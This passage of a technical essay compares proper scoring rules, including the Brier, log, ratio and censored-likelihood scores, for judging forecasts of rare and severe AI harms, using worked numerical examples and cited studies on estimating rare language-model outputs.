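On average, these equal the losses the forecaster would have had with true outcomes. The correction can change which forecaster scores better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared AI weather models with a physics-based system. When they checked forecasts against one reconstruction of past temperatures, the physics-based system had better Brier scores for the most extreme heat. After they corrected for errors in that reconstruction, using a second dataset as the truth, the AI models had better scores. They let the error rates vary with the forecast, which kept the estimate unbiased but made the score improper.

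For very rare harms, the error rates are hard to know well enough. In the example above, a false-positive rate 10% higher than the judge believes would add as many false alarms as there are real harm cases. Even to measure that rate to within about 10%, people would have to check about ten million harmless responses, enough to find about 100 false alarms.

### The forecaster who always says zero

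The main objection to the Brier score is that it barely penalizes forecasters for calling a rare danger impossible. The table returns to the example of a 1-in-10,000 harm, with 100 harm cases in a million responses, and adds a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero.

| Forecast | Loss on 100 harm cases | Loss on 999,900 harmless responses | Total loss | Excess loss per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
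| Zero | 100.0000 | 0 | 100.0000 | 0.00000001 |
| Low (1 in 1,000,000) | 99.9998 | 0.000001 | 99.9998 | 0.00000001 |
| Accurate (1 in 10,000) | 99.9800 | 0.0100 | 99.9900 | 0 |
| High (1 in 100) | 98.0100 | 99.9900 | 198.0000 | 0.0001 |

Under the Brier score, the high forecaster's excess loss is 10,000 times the low forecaster's, compared with about 26 times under the log score. The forecaster who always says zero has a Brier score of 0.0001 per response, and the accurate forecaster has 0.00009999.

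The rule is still proper despite this small gap, and with enough data the accurate forecaster will win. But a forecast of zero beats the accurate one whenever harm occurs in the test at less than half its true rate. In a test of 30,000 responses with three expected harm cases, this happens about 20% of the time. Under the log score, a forecast of zero wins only if no harm occurs, which happens about 5% of the time.

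A forecast of zero also has a lower expected Brier loss than any forecast more than twice the true rate. Jewson (2004) criticizes the score for such cases in *The problem with the Brier score*. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 10, a forecast of zero has a lower expected loss than a forecast of 1 in 4. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, zero has a lower expected loss than 1 in 400. In the first case, Jewson considered 1 in 4 a fairly good estimate and zero "a disaster", because the event would prove it wrong one time in ten. Jewson recommends replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, which is equivalent to using the log score.

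Jewson admitted that this is an appeal to intuition and can't be proved. It concerns people who must choose a forecast before they know what decisions they will use it for. A defender of the Brier score could reply that absolute errors are what matter if those decisions might call for action at any probability from 0 to 100%, with all thresholds equally likely. That assumption poorly describes decisions about rare harms, where someone may need to act on a risk of 1 in 1,000. The log score fits Jewson's intuition better, though it doesn't always favor the higher forecast. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the log score gives a forecast of 1 in 400 a better score on average than an underestimate only if the underestimate is below about 1 in 3,700.

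Mixing rare events with common ones makes the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the others has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the overall rate of the rare events but lowers the average score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15, gets the better (lower) overall score of about 0.10.

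*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using two scores. The researchers asked AI models to forecast events in simulated worlds, then replayed each world from the same point, usually 1,000 times, to estimate the true probabilities. They used the excess Brier score for events with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the excess log score for rarer ones. All 24 models overestimated the rare events in a simulated city, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who always said zero would have beaten every model on these events. Outside a simulation, a judge doesn't know the true probabilities and so can't use them to choose a score for each question.

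### Skill scores

Meteorologists often report a Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster with a reference, usually someone who always gives the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score)

A perfect score is 100%, matching the reference gives 0%, and doing worse than the reference gives a negative number. In the running example, the accurate forecaster predicts the base rate, so their skill is 0%. The low forecaster gets −0.0098%, the one who always says zero gets −0.01%, and the high forecaster gets −98%.

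These numbers are easier to read than 0.00009999, but the ranking is the same because the judge has divided every forecaster's loss by the same number. The penalty for the high forecast is still 10,000 times the penalty for the low one. The top of the scale is also misleading. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* argues that a perfect score is often unattainable because of uncertainty outside a forecaster's control. For a rare harm, a score of 100% would require knowing exactly which responses will be harmful. The forecaster who traced nine-tenths of the harm to 1% of responses has a skill of 0.8%.

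Skill scores can change a ranking if the judge calculates them separately for each kind of event and then averages them. In Paleka and colleagues' example, the forecaster who predicts rare events perfectly has a skill of 100% on rare events and 0% on common ones, which averages to 50%. The other forecaster has 0% and 40%, which averages to 20%, and now loses. Averaging this way gives rare events more weight as a group, but among forecasts of the same rare event, a forecast of zero still scores almost as well as the true probability.

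The judge also has to fix the reference forecast in advance. If the reference is instead the base rate from the outcomes being scored, the skill score's denominator is smaller when harm is less frequent, so errors in those runs count for more. With 10 expected harm cases, a forecaster would then score best on average by reporting a rate about 12% below the true one. If no harm occurs, the denominator is zero and the skill score is undefined.

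## The case for weighting small probabilities

Any proper score for a yes/no event amounts to a weighted sum of the losses from simple decisions. The Brier score weights these decisions equally, so it barely separates a forecast of zero from a forecast of 1 in 10,000. A judge who cares about rare harms can choose a rule that gives more weight to decisions in which even a tiny risk justifies a precaution.

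### One release decision

Suppose a company can release a model now or delay it for more safety work. Delaying costs 1 unit and prevents a particular harm. Releasing now costs nothing if the harm doesn't occur and 10,000 units if it does. If the harm has probability q, releasing now costs 10,000q on average, so the company should delay when q exceeds 1 in 10,000. This threshold is the cost–loss ratio, the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

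If the true risk is 1 in 2,000, the company loses 5 units on average by releasing, 4 more than by delaying. It loses those 4 extra units whether the forecast is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, because either forecast leads it to release. Forecasts of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2 both lead it to delay, so it loses nothing extra. This decision depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 1 in 10,000.

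A judge can turn the decision into a scoring rule by penalizing the forecaster for avoidable costs. If the company releases and the harm occurs, it loses 10,000 when a delay would have cost 1, so 9,999 was avoidable. If it delays and no harm would have occurred, 1 was avoidable. Dividing these amounts by 10,000 gives a loss of 1 − c for a missed harm and c for a needless precaution, where c is the cost–loss ratio. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same two costs for a fault that nobody reviewed and for an unnecessary review. The rule is proper because the true probability always leads to the decision with the lower average cost, but it isn't strictly proper because many other forecasts lead to the same decision.

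### From one decision to a scoring rule

The people who use a forecast usually face several decisions with different thresholds. Let w(c) be the weight that the judge gives to threshold c. Adding up the avoidable costs over all thresholds gives

- loss if the harm occurs: L(p, 1) = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc
- loss if it doesn't: L(p, 0) = ∫ from 0 to p of c · w(c) dc

If the harm occurs, the forecaster is penalized for every threshold above the forecast p, because people with those thresholds took no precautions. If it doesn't occur, the forecaster is penalized for every threshold below p, because people with those thresholds took precautions they didn't need. Forecasting the true probability leads to the best decision at each threshold, so it also minimizes the expected total penalty, whatever the weights. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

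More surprisingly, the converse also holds, so every proper rule for a yes/no event has this form, apart from some technical exceptions. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and Savage in 1971, with the most general version by Schervish in 1989. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this result to the Fourier transform, which breaks a complicated signal into simple waves.

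For a smooth rule the proof is short. The expected loss must have zero slope when the forecast equals the true probability q, so q · L′(q, 1) + (1 − q) · L′(q, 0) = 0, where the dash means the slope with respect to the forecast. Rearranging gives L′(q, 0)/q = −L′(q, 1)/(1 − q), and this common value is the weight w(q). The slope of the expected loss at any forecast p is then (p − q) · w(p), and the excess loss is

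∫ between p and q of |c − q| · w(c) dc

Only thresholds between the forecast and the truth contribute, because those are the only ones at which the two lead to different decisions.

Putting more weight on low thresholds also penalizes underestimates of harm more heavily while keeping the scoring rule proper. Multiplying the loss after a bad outcome would instead give forecasters a reason to exaggerate the risk.

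Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues from Schervish's theorem that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face, and that it can differ from one proposition to another. For example, someone who gives rain a 30% chance may use that number to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walk, or accept a bet, without knowing which of these choices will come up. By the same reasoning, someone scoring forecasts of AI behavior could use one set of weights for rude replies and another for sabotage.

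### What the common rules weight

The weights follow from the slopes given earlier. The expected Brier loss has slope 2(p − q), so w(c) = 2 at every threshold. The expected log loss has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). A third rule, the ratio score, has w(c) = 1/c². The table gives each rule's total weight in each of four bands of thresholds. The rules have different scales, so the weights are comparable only within a column.

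| Thresholds | Brier | Log | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.00018 | 2.30 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.0018 | 2.30 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.018 | 2.31 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 2.40 | 90 |

The Brier score puts only 1% of its weight on thresholds below 0.01. The log score gives about equal weight to each tenfold band near zero, such as 0.001 to 0.01, and the ratio score gives each band ten times the weight of the one above it. *Every pooling rule has its world* checked the log weights numerically in a simulated betting game. Weighting the extra loss at each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)) reproduced the gap in log score between a forecaster and a perfectly informed one to four decimal places.

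The log score gives each band equal weight, but when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, it penalizes a hundredfold overestimate 26 times as heavily as a hundredfold underestimate. This is because needless precautions can waste more than missed ones. At that rate, failing to take a worthwhile precaution loses at most 0.0001 of the loss the harm would cause, since that is the whole expected loss, while taking a needless precaution at a threshold just under 1 in 100 loses almost 0.01 of it. To offset this, a rule needs weights that rise faster than 1/c as the threshold c falls.

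### The ratio score

With w(c) = 1/c², the loss on a harm case is the integral of (1 − c)/c² from p to 1, which equals 1/p + ln p − 1. On a harmless response the loss is the integral of 1/c, which is ln p plus a constant. (The integral has to start somewhere above zero, because it is infinite otherwise.) Dropping the constants, which no forecaster can affect, and writing y = 1 for harm and y = 0 for no harm, the score is

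y/p + ln p

Its expected value, q/p + ln p, has slope (p − q)/p² and is lowest at p = q, where it equals 1 + ln q. The excess loss is therefore

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

This depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the forecast. Engineers call it the Itakura–Saito divergence, after a 1968 paper on telephony. The table applies the score to the running example of 100 harm cases in a million responses. Many of the losses are negative, but only the differences between forecasters' losses matter.

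| Forecast | Loss on each harm case | Loss on each harmless response | Average loss | Excess loss per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 in 1,000,000) | 999,986.2 | −13.8 | 86.2 | 94.4 |
| Accurate (1 in 10,000) | 9,990.8 | −9.2 | −8.2 | 0 |
| High (1 in 100) | 95.4 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 3.6 |

The ratio score reverses the log score's asymmetry, penalizing the hundredfold underestimate about 26 times as heavily as the hundredfold overestimate. For small probabilities, its penalty for an error by a given factor equals the log score's penalty for an error by the same factor in the opposite direction, divided by the true rate q.

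The division by q matters when a judge averages over behaviors of different rarity. Under the log score, a hundredfold underestimate of a 1-in-1,000 harm produces an excess loss of about 0.0036. The same mistake about a 1-in-10,000,000 harm produces about 0.00000036, so the rarer harm hardly affects the average. Under the ratio score, the excess loss is 94.4 for both mistakes.

The ratio score's harsher penalty for low forecasts also lowers the harm rate at which the low and high forecasters tie, from 1 in 920 under the log score to about 1 in 109,000. The low forecaster scores better only if harm is rarer than that. However, the ratio score is also more vulnerable to false alarms. In the earlier example of a grader that flags harmless responses, the false flags turned the better forecaster's lead into a deficit about twice as large under the log score and about five times as large under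 the ratio score.

### A test on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center used the ratio score to compare methods for estimating very small probabilities. The methods estimated how often a language model would produce one particular token (a word or word fragment) when its input came from a specified random source. Wu and Hilton wanted a proper scoring rule in which the most common outputs would not dominate the result. Squared error was unsuitable because it treats an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as practically perfect.

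Wu and Hilton tested the estimation methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code tokens and Spanish words. For each model and kind of input, they measured the true token frequencies on about 4.3 billion samples, then chose up to 256 target tokens with frequencies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 model runs, so simply counting how often a target token appeared would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

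Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target token likely and then corrects for that selection. One changed the probabilities of the input tokens separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs. Two more methods extrapolated from ordinary samples of the model's internal activity or output scores. The simpler one assumed a bell curve. The other, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each sample of internal activity into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them into billions of artificial samples. The table shows each method's average ratio loss and that of the best single guess for all the tokens, which stands in for simple counting.

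| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models, but the estimates were still rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 by always underestimating by a factor of about 3.8 or always overestimating by a factor of about 11. The methods ranked in the same order when Wu and Hilton used squared error between the logarithms of the probabilities, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

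Wu and Hilton could compare each estimate with a measured probability, so they used the excess-loss formula directly. Someone scoring deployment forecasts usually has only a list of outcomes and must use y/p + ln p. The targets were also far simpler than the harms that worry developers. Wu and Hilton note that a single bad token would be easy to filter out, whereas real misbehavior is likely to involve long outputs or actions in the world.

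### No limit on the reward for small forecasts

The ratio score has a serious defect. Its loss on a harmless response is ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches zero, so halving a forecast lowers the loss by 0.69 per harmless response, however small the forecast already is. Under the log score, the lowest possible loss on a harmless response is zero, and the accurate forecaster is already within 0.0001 of that.

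In a test of 1,000 responses with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that no harm occurs. If none does, the accurate forecaster scores −9.2 per response and someone who said 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ scores −230, where lower scores are better. The rule is still proper, because the second forecaster receives an enormous penalty in the rare test where harm occurs. But a judge who runs only one test will usually see the second forecaster win by a wide margin. Someone who says exactly zero has an infinitely good score until a harm case occurs.

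According to Buja and colleagues, avoiding this requires the integral of c(1 − c)w(c) to be finite. In 2005 they knew of no proposed rule that violated this condition. The ratio score violates the condition because the integrand behaves like 1/c near zero, which makes the integral infinite.

Wu and Hilton had a related problem with estimates of exactly zero, which make the excess loss infinite. They adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that raised the zeros to small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They instead change the rule by adding a small constant ε to the threshold, so that the weight is 1/(c + ε)². Both losses then stay finite even for a forecast of zero.

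The rule of thumb is to set ε to one hundredth of the smallest true probability, divided by the largest error factor of interest. For the running example, that gives 0.00000001. The low forecaster's excess loss hardly changes, from 94.4 to 93.4, and a forecaster who says zero gets about 9,991. The reward for a small forecast on a harmless response is now limited too. The judge must decide in advance how rare a harm the score should handle, because forecasts far below ε all get nearly the same score.

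### Choosing how steeply the weights rise

The ratio score belongs to a family with weights 1/cᵏ, where a larger power k puts more weight on small thresholds. Parulekar and Liu prove that a power of 1.5 gives equal penalties to an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor. Powers equally far above and below 1.5 swap the relative penalties for these two errors, as the running example shows.

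| Power k | Corresponding rule | Penalty for the high forecast ÷ penalty for the low forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 10,000 |
| 1 | Log, near zero | 26 |
| 1.5 | Equal penalties | 1 |
| 2 | Ratio | 1/26 |
| 3 | Mirror image of Brier | 1/10,000 |

When Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's test with their own new method, the choice of power changed which method scored better. At a power of 1.5, the new method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. At a power of 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better. It tended to overestimate, and the steeper weights penalize that error less. Some of the difference may be noise in the rarest cases. A token with a true probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so even its measured frequency has a standard error of about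 48%.

Parulekar and Liu suggest a power of 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for product safety oversight and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The last range is very high. Even at a power of 3, the score penalizes large overestimates so little compared with underestimates that it barely separates a careful forecaster from one who says 1% about everything. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes underestimates of small probabilities too little.

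A power of 1.5 looks like a better starting point when the judge has no particular decision in mind, and it avoids the ratio score's unlimited reward. Buja and colleagues derived a rule with the same weights near zero from the loss used in boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak classifiers. Under their rule, the loss is √((1 − p)/p) on a harm case and √(p/(1 − p)) on a harmless response. In the running example, the low and high forecasters both have an excess loss of about 0.081. A forecast of zero still has an infinite loss if the harm occurs, as it does under the log score.

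### The beta family and a misleading description

Buja and colleagues also introduced a more flexible set of weights, the beta family:

w(c) = cᵃ⁻¹(1 − c)ᵇ⁻¹

Setting a = b = 1 gives the Brier score, a = b = 0 gives the log score, and a = b = −½ gives the boosting loss. The ratio score has a = −1 and b = 1, just outside the range where rewards are limited. When a and b are both above 1, the weights form a hump that a judge can place around the threshold of interest. The average threshold under these weights is a/(a + b).

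In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used Beta(2,8), a member of the beta family, as one of five rewards for training AI forecasters. They describe it as placing greater weight on errors at lower probabilities. That description fits their news questions, about 27% of which resolved yes, but it would badly mislead someone who chose the rule for rare harms.

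The weights of Beta(2,8) are proportional to c(1 − c)⁷, so they peak at a threshold of 0.125 and fall to zero as the threshold approaches zero. When both rules are scaled so that their weights add up to 1, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than the Brier score to every threshold below about 0.015. Only 0.34% of its weight lies below 0.01, compared with 1% for the Brier score. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, its weight is about 1/140 of the Brier score's. In the running example, Beta(2,8) penalizes the high forecast about 1.9 million times as heavily as the low one, compared with 10,000 times for the Brier score.

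*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses a Beta(2,4) weighting to score AI agents' forecasts of their own success. The weighting peaks at a probability of 0.25 and puts only about 0.1% of its weight below 0.01. It may suit forecasts of success on ordinary tasks, but it is a poor choice for forecasts of rare failures.

A beta rule needs *a* below 1 to stress small probabilities throughout the range near zero, and a very large *b* to concentrate on one small threshold. An average threshold of 1 in 10,000, for example, requires something like Beta(2, 19,998). A judge can check any proposed rule by calculating how much weight it puts below the largest harm rate that matters.

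### When people disagree about costs

The obvious objection to choosing weights is that people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A delay costs the developer money, while the public may suffer most of the harm from dangerous behavior. Whoever sets the weights can also influence which forecaster wins, and may have already seen the forecasts. Buja and colleagues suggest averaging over a range of plausible values when nobody knows exactly how bad each error is, but that doesn't help people who disagree about the range.

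Every proper score implies a set of weights over cost ratios, so using a standard score still means choosing weights. The same can be true of measures that seem unrelated to costs, such as the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks risky cases above safe ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a result by the statistician David Hand that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure amounts to an average over cost ratios, with weights that are hard to justify.

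A judge can instead report the results separately for each threshold, in a plot called a Murphy diagram. The table gives these results for the running example, assuming that a company can pay a person to check each response and that the check always prevents the harm. Each entry is the extra cost per million responses of relying on that forecast instead of the true rate, measured in multiples of the cost of one harm.

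| Cost of a check ÷ cost of the harm | Low forecaster | High forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 98 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 900 |
| 1 in 200 | 0 | 4,900 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 0 |

If someone judges that a check costs 1/100,000 as much as the harm, the high forecast leads to the right decision, while the low forecast leads to an avoidable loss equivalent to 90 harms. If they judge that it costs 1/1,000 as much, the low forecast leads to the right decision. When a check costs extremely little or extremely much relative to the harm, both forecasts lead to the same decision as the true probability.

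If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, no proper scoring rule can rank the first below the second, whatever weights it uses. If their curves cross, as they do here, people only need to agree on which side of the crossing their cost ratios fall. A regulator who puts the cost ratio at 1 in 500,000 and a developer who puts it at 1 in 20,000 differ by a factor of 25, but both would do better with the high forecast.

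## The case for weighting severe outcomes

Weighting thresholds changes how heavily a score penalizes errors about small probabilities, but the score still treats all harm cases alike. An AI agent that deletes a colleague's draft counts the same as one that wipes a company's backups. A judge who worries mainly about lost backups may want them to count for more. Proper rules can do this, but multiplying the loss whenever a severe outcome occurs doesn't work.

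### Multiplying the loss after a harm

In the die example, the judge multiplied the loss on a six by five. Judges of rare harms would be tempted to use much larger factors. Suppose the judge multiplies the loss on every harm case by a and leaves the loss on harmless cases alone. If harm has a true probability of q, the expected loss is

aq · L(p, 1) + (1 − q) · L(p, 0)

Dividing this by aq + 1 − q, which doesn't depend on the forecast, gives the ordinary expected loss for an event with probability

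aq/(aq + 1 − q)

If a judge counts each harm case a times, the best probability to report under any strictly proper rule is the one whose odds are a times the true odds. For example, if the true probability is 0.1% and a is 1,000, the best report is about 50%. With the log score weighted this way, reporting 0.1% gives an expected loss of 6.91, compared with 1.39 for reporting 50%.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome rewards misreporting. The best report gives each outcome a probability proportional to its weight times its true probability, so forecasters gain by moving probability toward the outcomes with the largest weights.

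The multiplied score also misleads a judge when every forecaster is honest. *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011) proposed two of the repaired rules described below. In a 2008 version of the paper, *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, they generated 10,000 records of 2,000 observations each from a bell curve. They scored the true curve and a heavier-tailed one as forecasts, counting the log score only for observations more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average. The heavier-tailed curve gives more probability to practically every value in that range, so it beat the true curve in almost every record.

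### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only in cases where harm occurred gives harmless cases a weight of zero. A forecaster then scores best by always reporting a 100% chance of harm, however rare harm is. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. An AI developer that reviews its forecasts only after an incident risks the same mistake, because the review will favor whoever predicts incidents most often and ignore their false alarms.

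Lerch and colleagues also simulated the dilemma, making each outcome the sum of a part that a good forecaster can foresee and a larger part that nobody can. The perfect forecaster knows the foreseeable part. The unconditional forecaster knows only how the outcome varies overall. The extremist knows the foreseeable part but always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the forecast. The last column of the table shows scores under the censored likelihood score, a proper rule explained below, with emphasis on the highest 5% of outcomes.

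| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% only | Censored likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

When scored on all cases, the extremist does by far the worst, but when scored only on the highest 5%, the extremist beats the perfect forecaster. If most of the variation in the outcome is predictable, the perfect forecaster wins on the extreme cases too. Rare misbehavior is probably closer to unpredictable, since even someone who knows a model's harm rate can seldom say which response will be harmful.

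Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They derive this from a formal model and find the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*.

### Weights that forecasters can't exploit

A severity weight gives forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities if it is the same whatever happens. A judge who cares 1,000 times as much about sabotage as about rudeness can multiply the sabotage score by 1,000, on harmless responses as well as harmful ones. This multiplies every forecaster's expected loss on sabotage by 1,000, so the true probability is still the best report. Sabotage then has more influence on an average over several behaviors, but the relative penalties for overestimating and underestimating its probability stay the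 same.

The judge can also concentrate on risky inputs, as long as the features used to pick them are known before the model responds. In the earlier example, where the model sometimes had permission to delete files, the judge could score forecasts on only the responses where it had that permission. Forecasters would still do best to report the true rate for those responses, 0.9%.

Forecasters must not be able to influence the selection either. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency that wants to know whether its costlier system, B, predicts heavy rain better than its automated system, A.

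- If the agency assesses only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's developers do best to forecast the average rainfall in such hours, even when heavy rain is unlikely.
- If it assesses hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can sometimes gain by forecasting exactly 20 mm, which brings in an hour that A seems likely to get wrong.
- If it assesses only hours in which A forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can't influence the choice. But A's developers can keep every forecast at or below 19.9 mm and avoid the comparison altogether.

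A judge of AI forecasts can avoid all three problems by selecting tasks from their prompts and permissions.

The judge must also stress the same range of outcomes for every forecaster. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) examines a log score that keeps full detail only in the central part of each forecaster's own distribution. If that part leaves out more than about 5% of the probability, a forecast with half the true variance gets a better expected score than the true distribution.

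Selecting cases by their outcomes is acceptable if the judge then reweights them to undo the selection. Suppose it is too expensive to run the forecasters on all million responses in the running example, so the judge keeps the 100 harm cases and a random 1% of the harmless ones. Harm then makes up about 1% of the sample, and the high forecaster, who said 1 in 100, gets a lower total log loss (561) than the accurate forecaster (922). If the judge counts each of the 9,999 retained harmless responses 100 times, the totals become about 10,510 and 1,021, as they were for the full million.

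### Scoring the amount of damage

A judge who records how bad each outcome was can give severe outcomes more weight without creating the forecaster's dilemma. In this example, an AI agent manages a company's files, and the judge measures damage in hours of lost work. The table gives the true probabilities and three wrong forecasts.

| Hours lost | True probability | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Wrong mix |
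|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90.9% | 81% | 90% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2% | 0.8% |

The judge treats any loss of more than five hours as severe. The true probability of severe damage is 1%. Two of the forecasts get this probability wrong by a factor of ten but correctly put 80% of severe cases at 10 hours. The "wrong mix" forecast gets the probability right but swaps the shares of the two severe levels.

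One way to score these forecasts starts from the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For any damage level z, a forecast implies a probability F(z) that the damage will be at most z. The CRPS takes the squared error of that probability and adds up the errors over all levels, so it combines the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the damage exceed z?" The threshold-weighted CRPS gives each question a weight w(z):

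∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the actual damage, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the damage was at most z and 0 otherwise. The rule is proper because the weight on each question doesn't depend on the answer. *Weighted scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software, traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler, and Gneiting and Ranjan developed it into a way of comparing forecasts.

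In the example, the judge sets w(z) to 1 above five hours and 0 below. At every level between 5 and 10 hours, the question is whether the damage will be severe, so the Brier score for that question counts five times. At every level between 10 and 20 hours, the question is whether the agent will lose 20 hours of work, so that Brier score counts ten times. If the agent loses 10 hours of work on a task, the true forecast scores 5(1 − 0.01)² + 10(0.002)², or about 4.90.

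Diks and colleagues took a different route, splitting each observation into two stages. The first stage reveals only whether the damage was severe, and the second reveals the exact amount. Let T be the forecast probability of severe damage and f(y) the forecast probability of the damage that occurred. Their two scores are

- conditional likelihood: −ln(f(y)/T) if the damage is severe, and 0 otherwise
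- censored likelihood: −ln f(y) if the damage is severe, and −ln(1 − T) otherwise

The conditional likelihood score uses only the second stage, and only for severe cases. The censored likelihood score also uses the first stage. It is named after censored observations in statistics, which are known only to lie beyond some limit.

The next table gives total losses over 1,000 tasks that match the true probabilities exactly: 990 without severe damage, eight that lose 10 hours and two that lose 20. It also includes the improper method of summing the log score over severe cases only.

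| Forecast | Log score, severe cases only | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 51.1 | 5.0 | 61.0 | 69.46 |
| Tenfold underestimate | 74.1 | 5.0 | 75.1 | 69.90 |
| Tenfold overestimate | 28.0 | 5.0 | 132.3 | 113.20 |
| Wrong mix | 59.4 | 13.3 | 69.3 | 69.82 |

The improper score ranks the tenfold overestimate first. The censored likelihood score and the threshold-weighted CRPS both rank the true probabilities first and the overestimate last.

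The conditional likelihood score is the same for the first three forecasts, because dividing by T cancels any error in the total. The overestimate gives 10 hours a probability of 8% out of a total of 10%, and the underestimate gives it 0.08% out of 0.1%. Both ratios are 0.8, the same as for the true probabilities. This is a serious fault in a score for rare harms, since developers usually want to know the total probability of severe damage first.

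Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, proved that adding any strictly proper yes/no score for T fixes the fault. If the added score is the log score, the sum equals the censored likelihood score. The true probabilities' score of 61.0 is the sum of 5.0 for the mix of severe outcomes and 56.0 for predicting whether damage would be severe.

None of these scores depends on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability among the milder outcomes. A forecaster who gave a 9% chance to no loss and a 90% chance to one lost hour, the reverse of the truth, would get the same score as the true forecast in every column of the table. Holzmann and Klar argue that such rules are meant to work this way, because a forecast that is poor outside the region of interest is just as useful to someone who cares only about that region. A judge might still want to see the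 errors about mild damage, because severe cases are few and a forecaster who gets the common outcomes badly wrong may not deserve much trust about the rare ones.

### How much extra weight severe outcomes get

Neither likelihood score gives a disaster more weight than the ordinary log score does. On a severe case, the censored likelihood score is −ln f(y), the same as the ordinary log loss. It emphasizes severe outcomes only in that it does not distinguish among mild ones.

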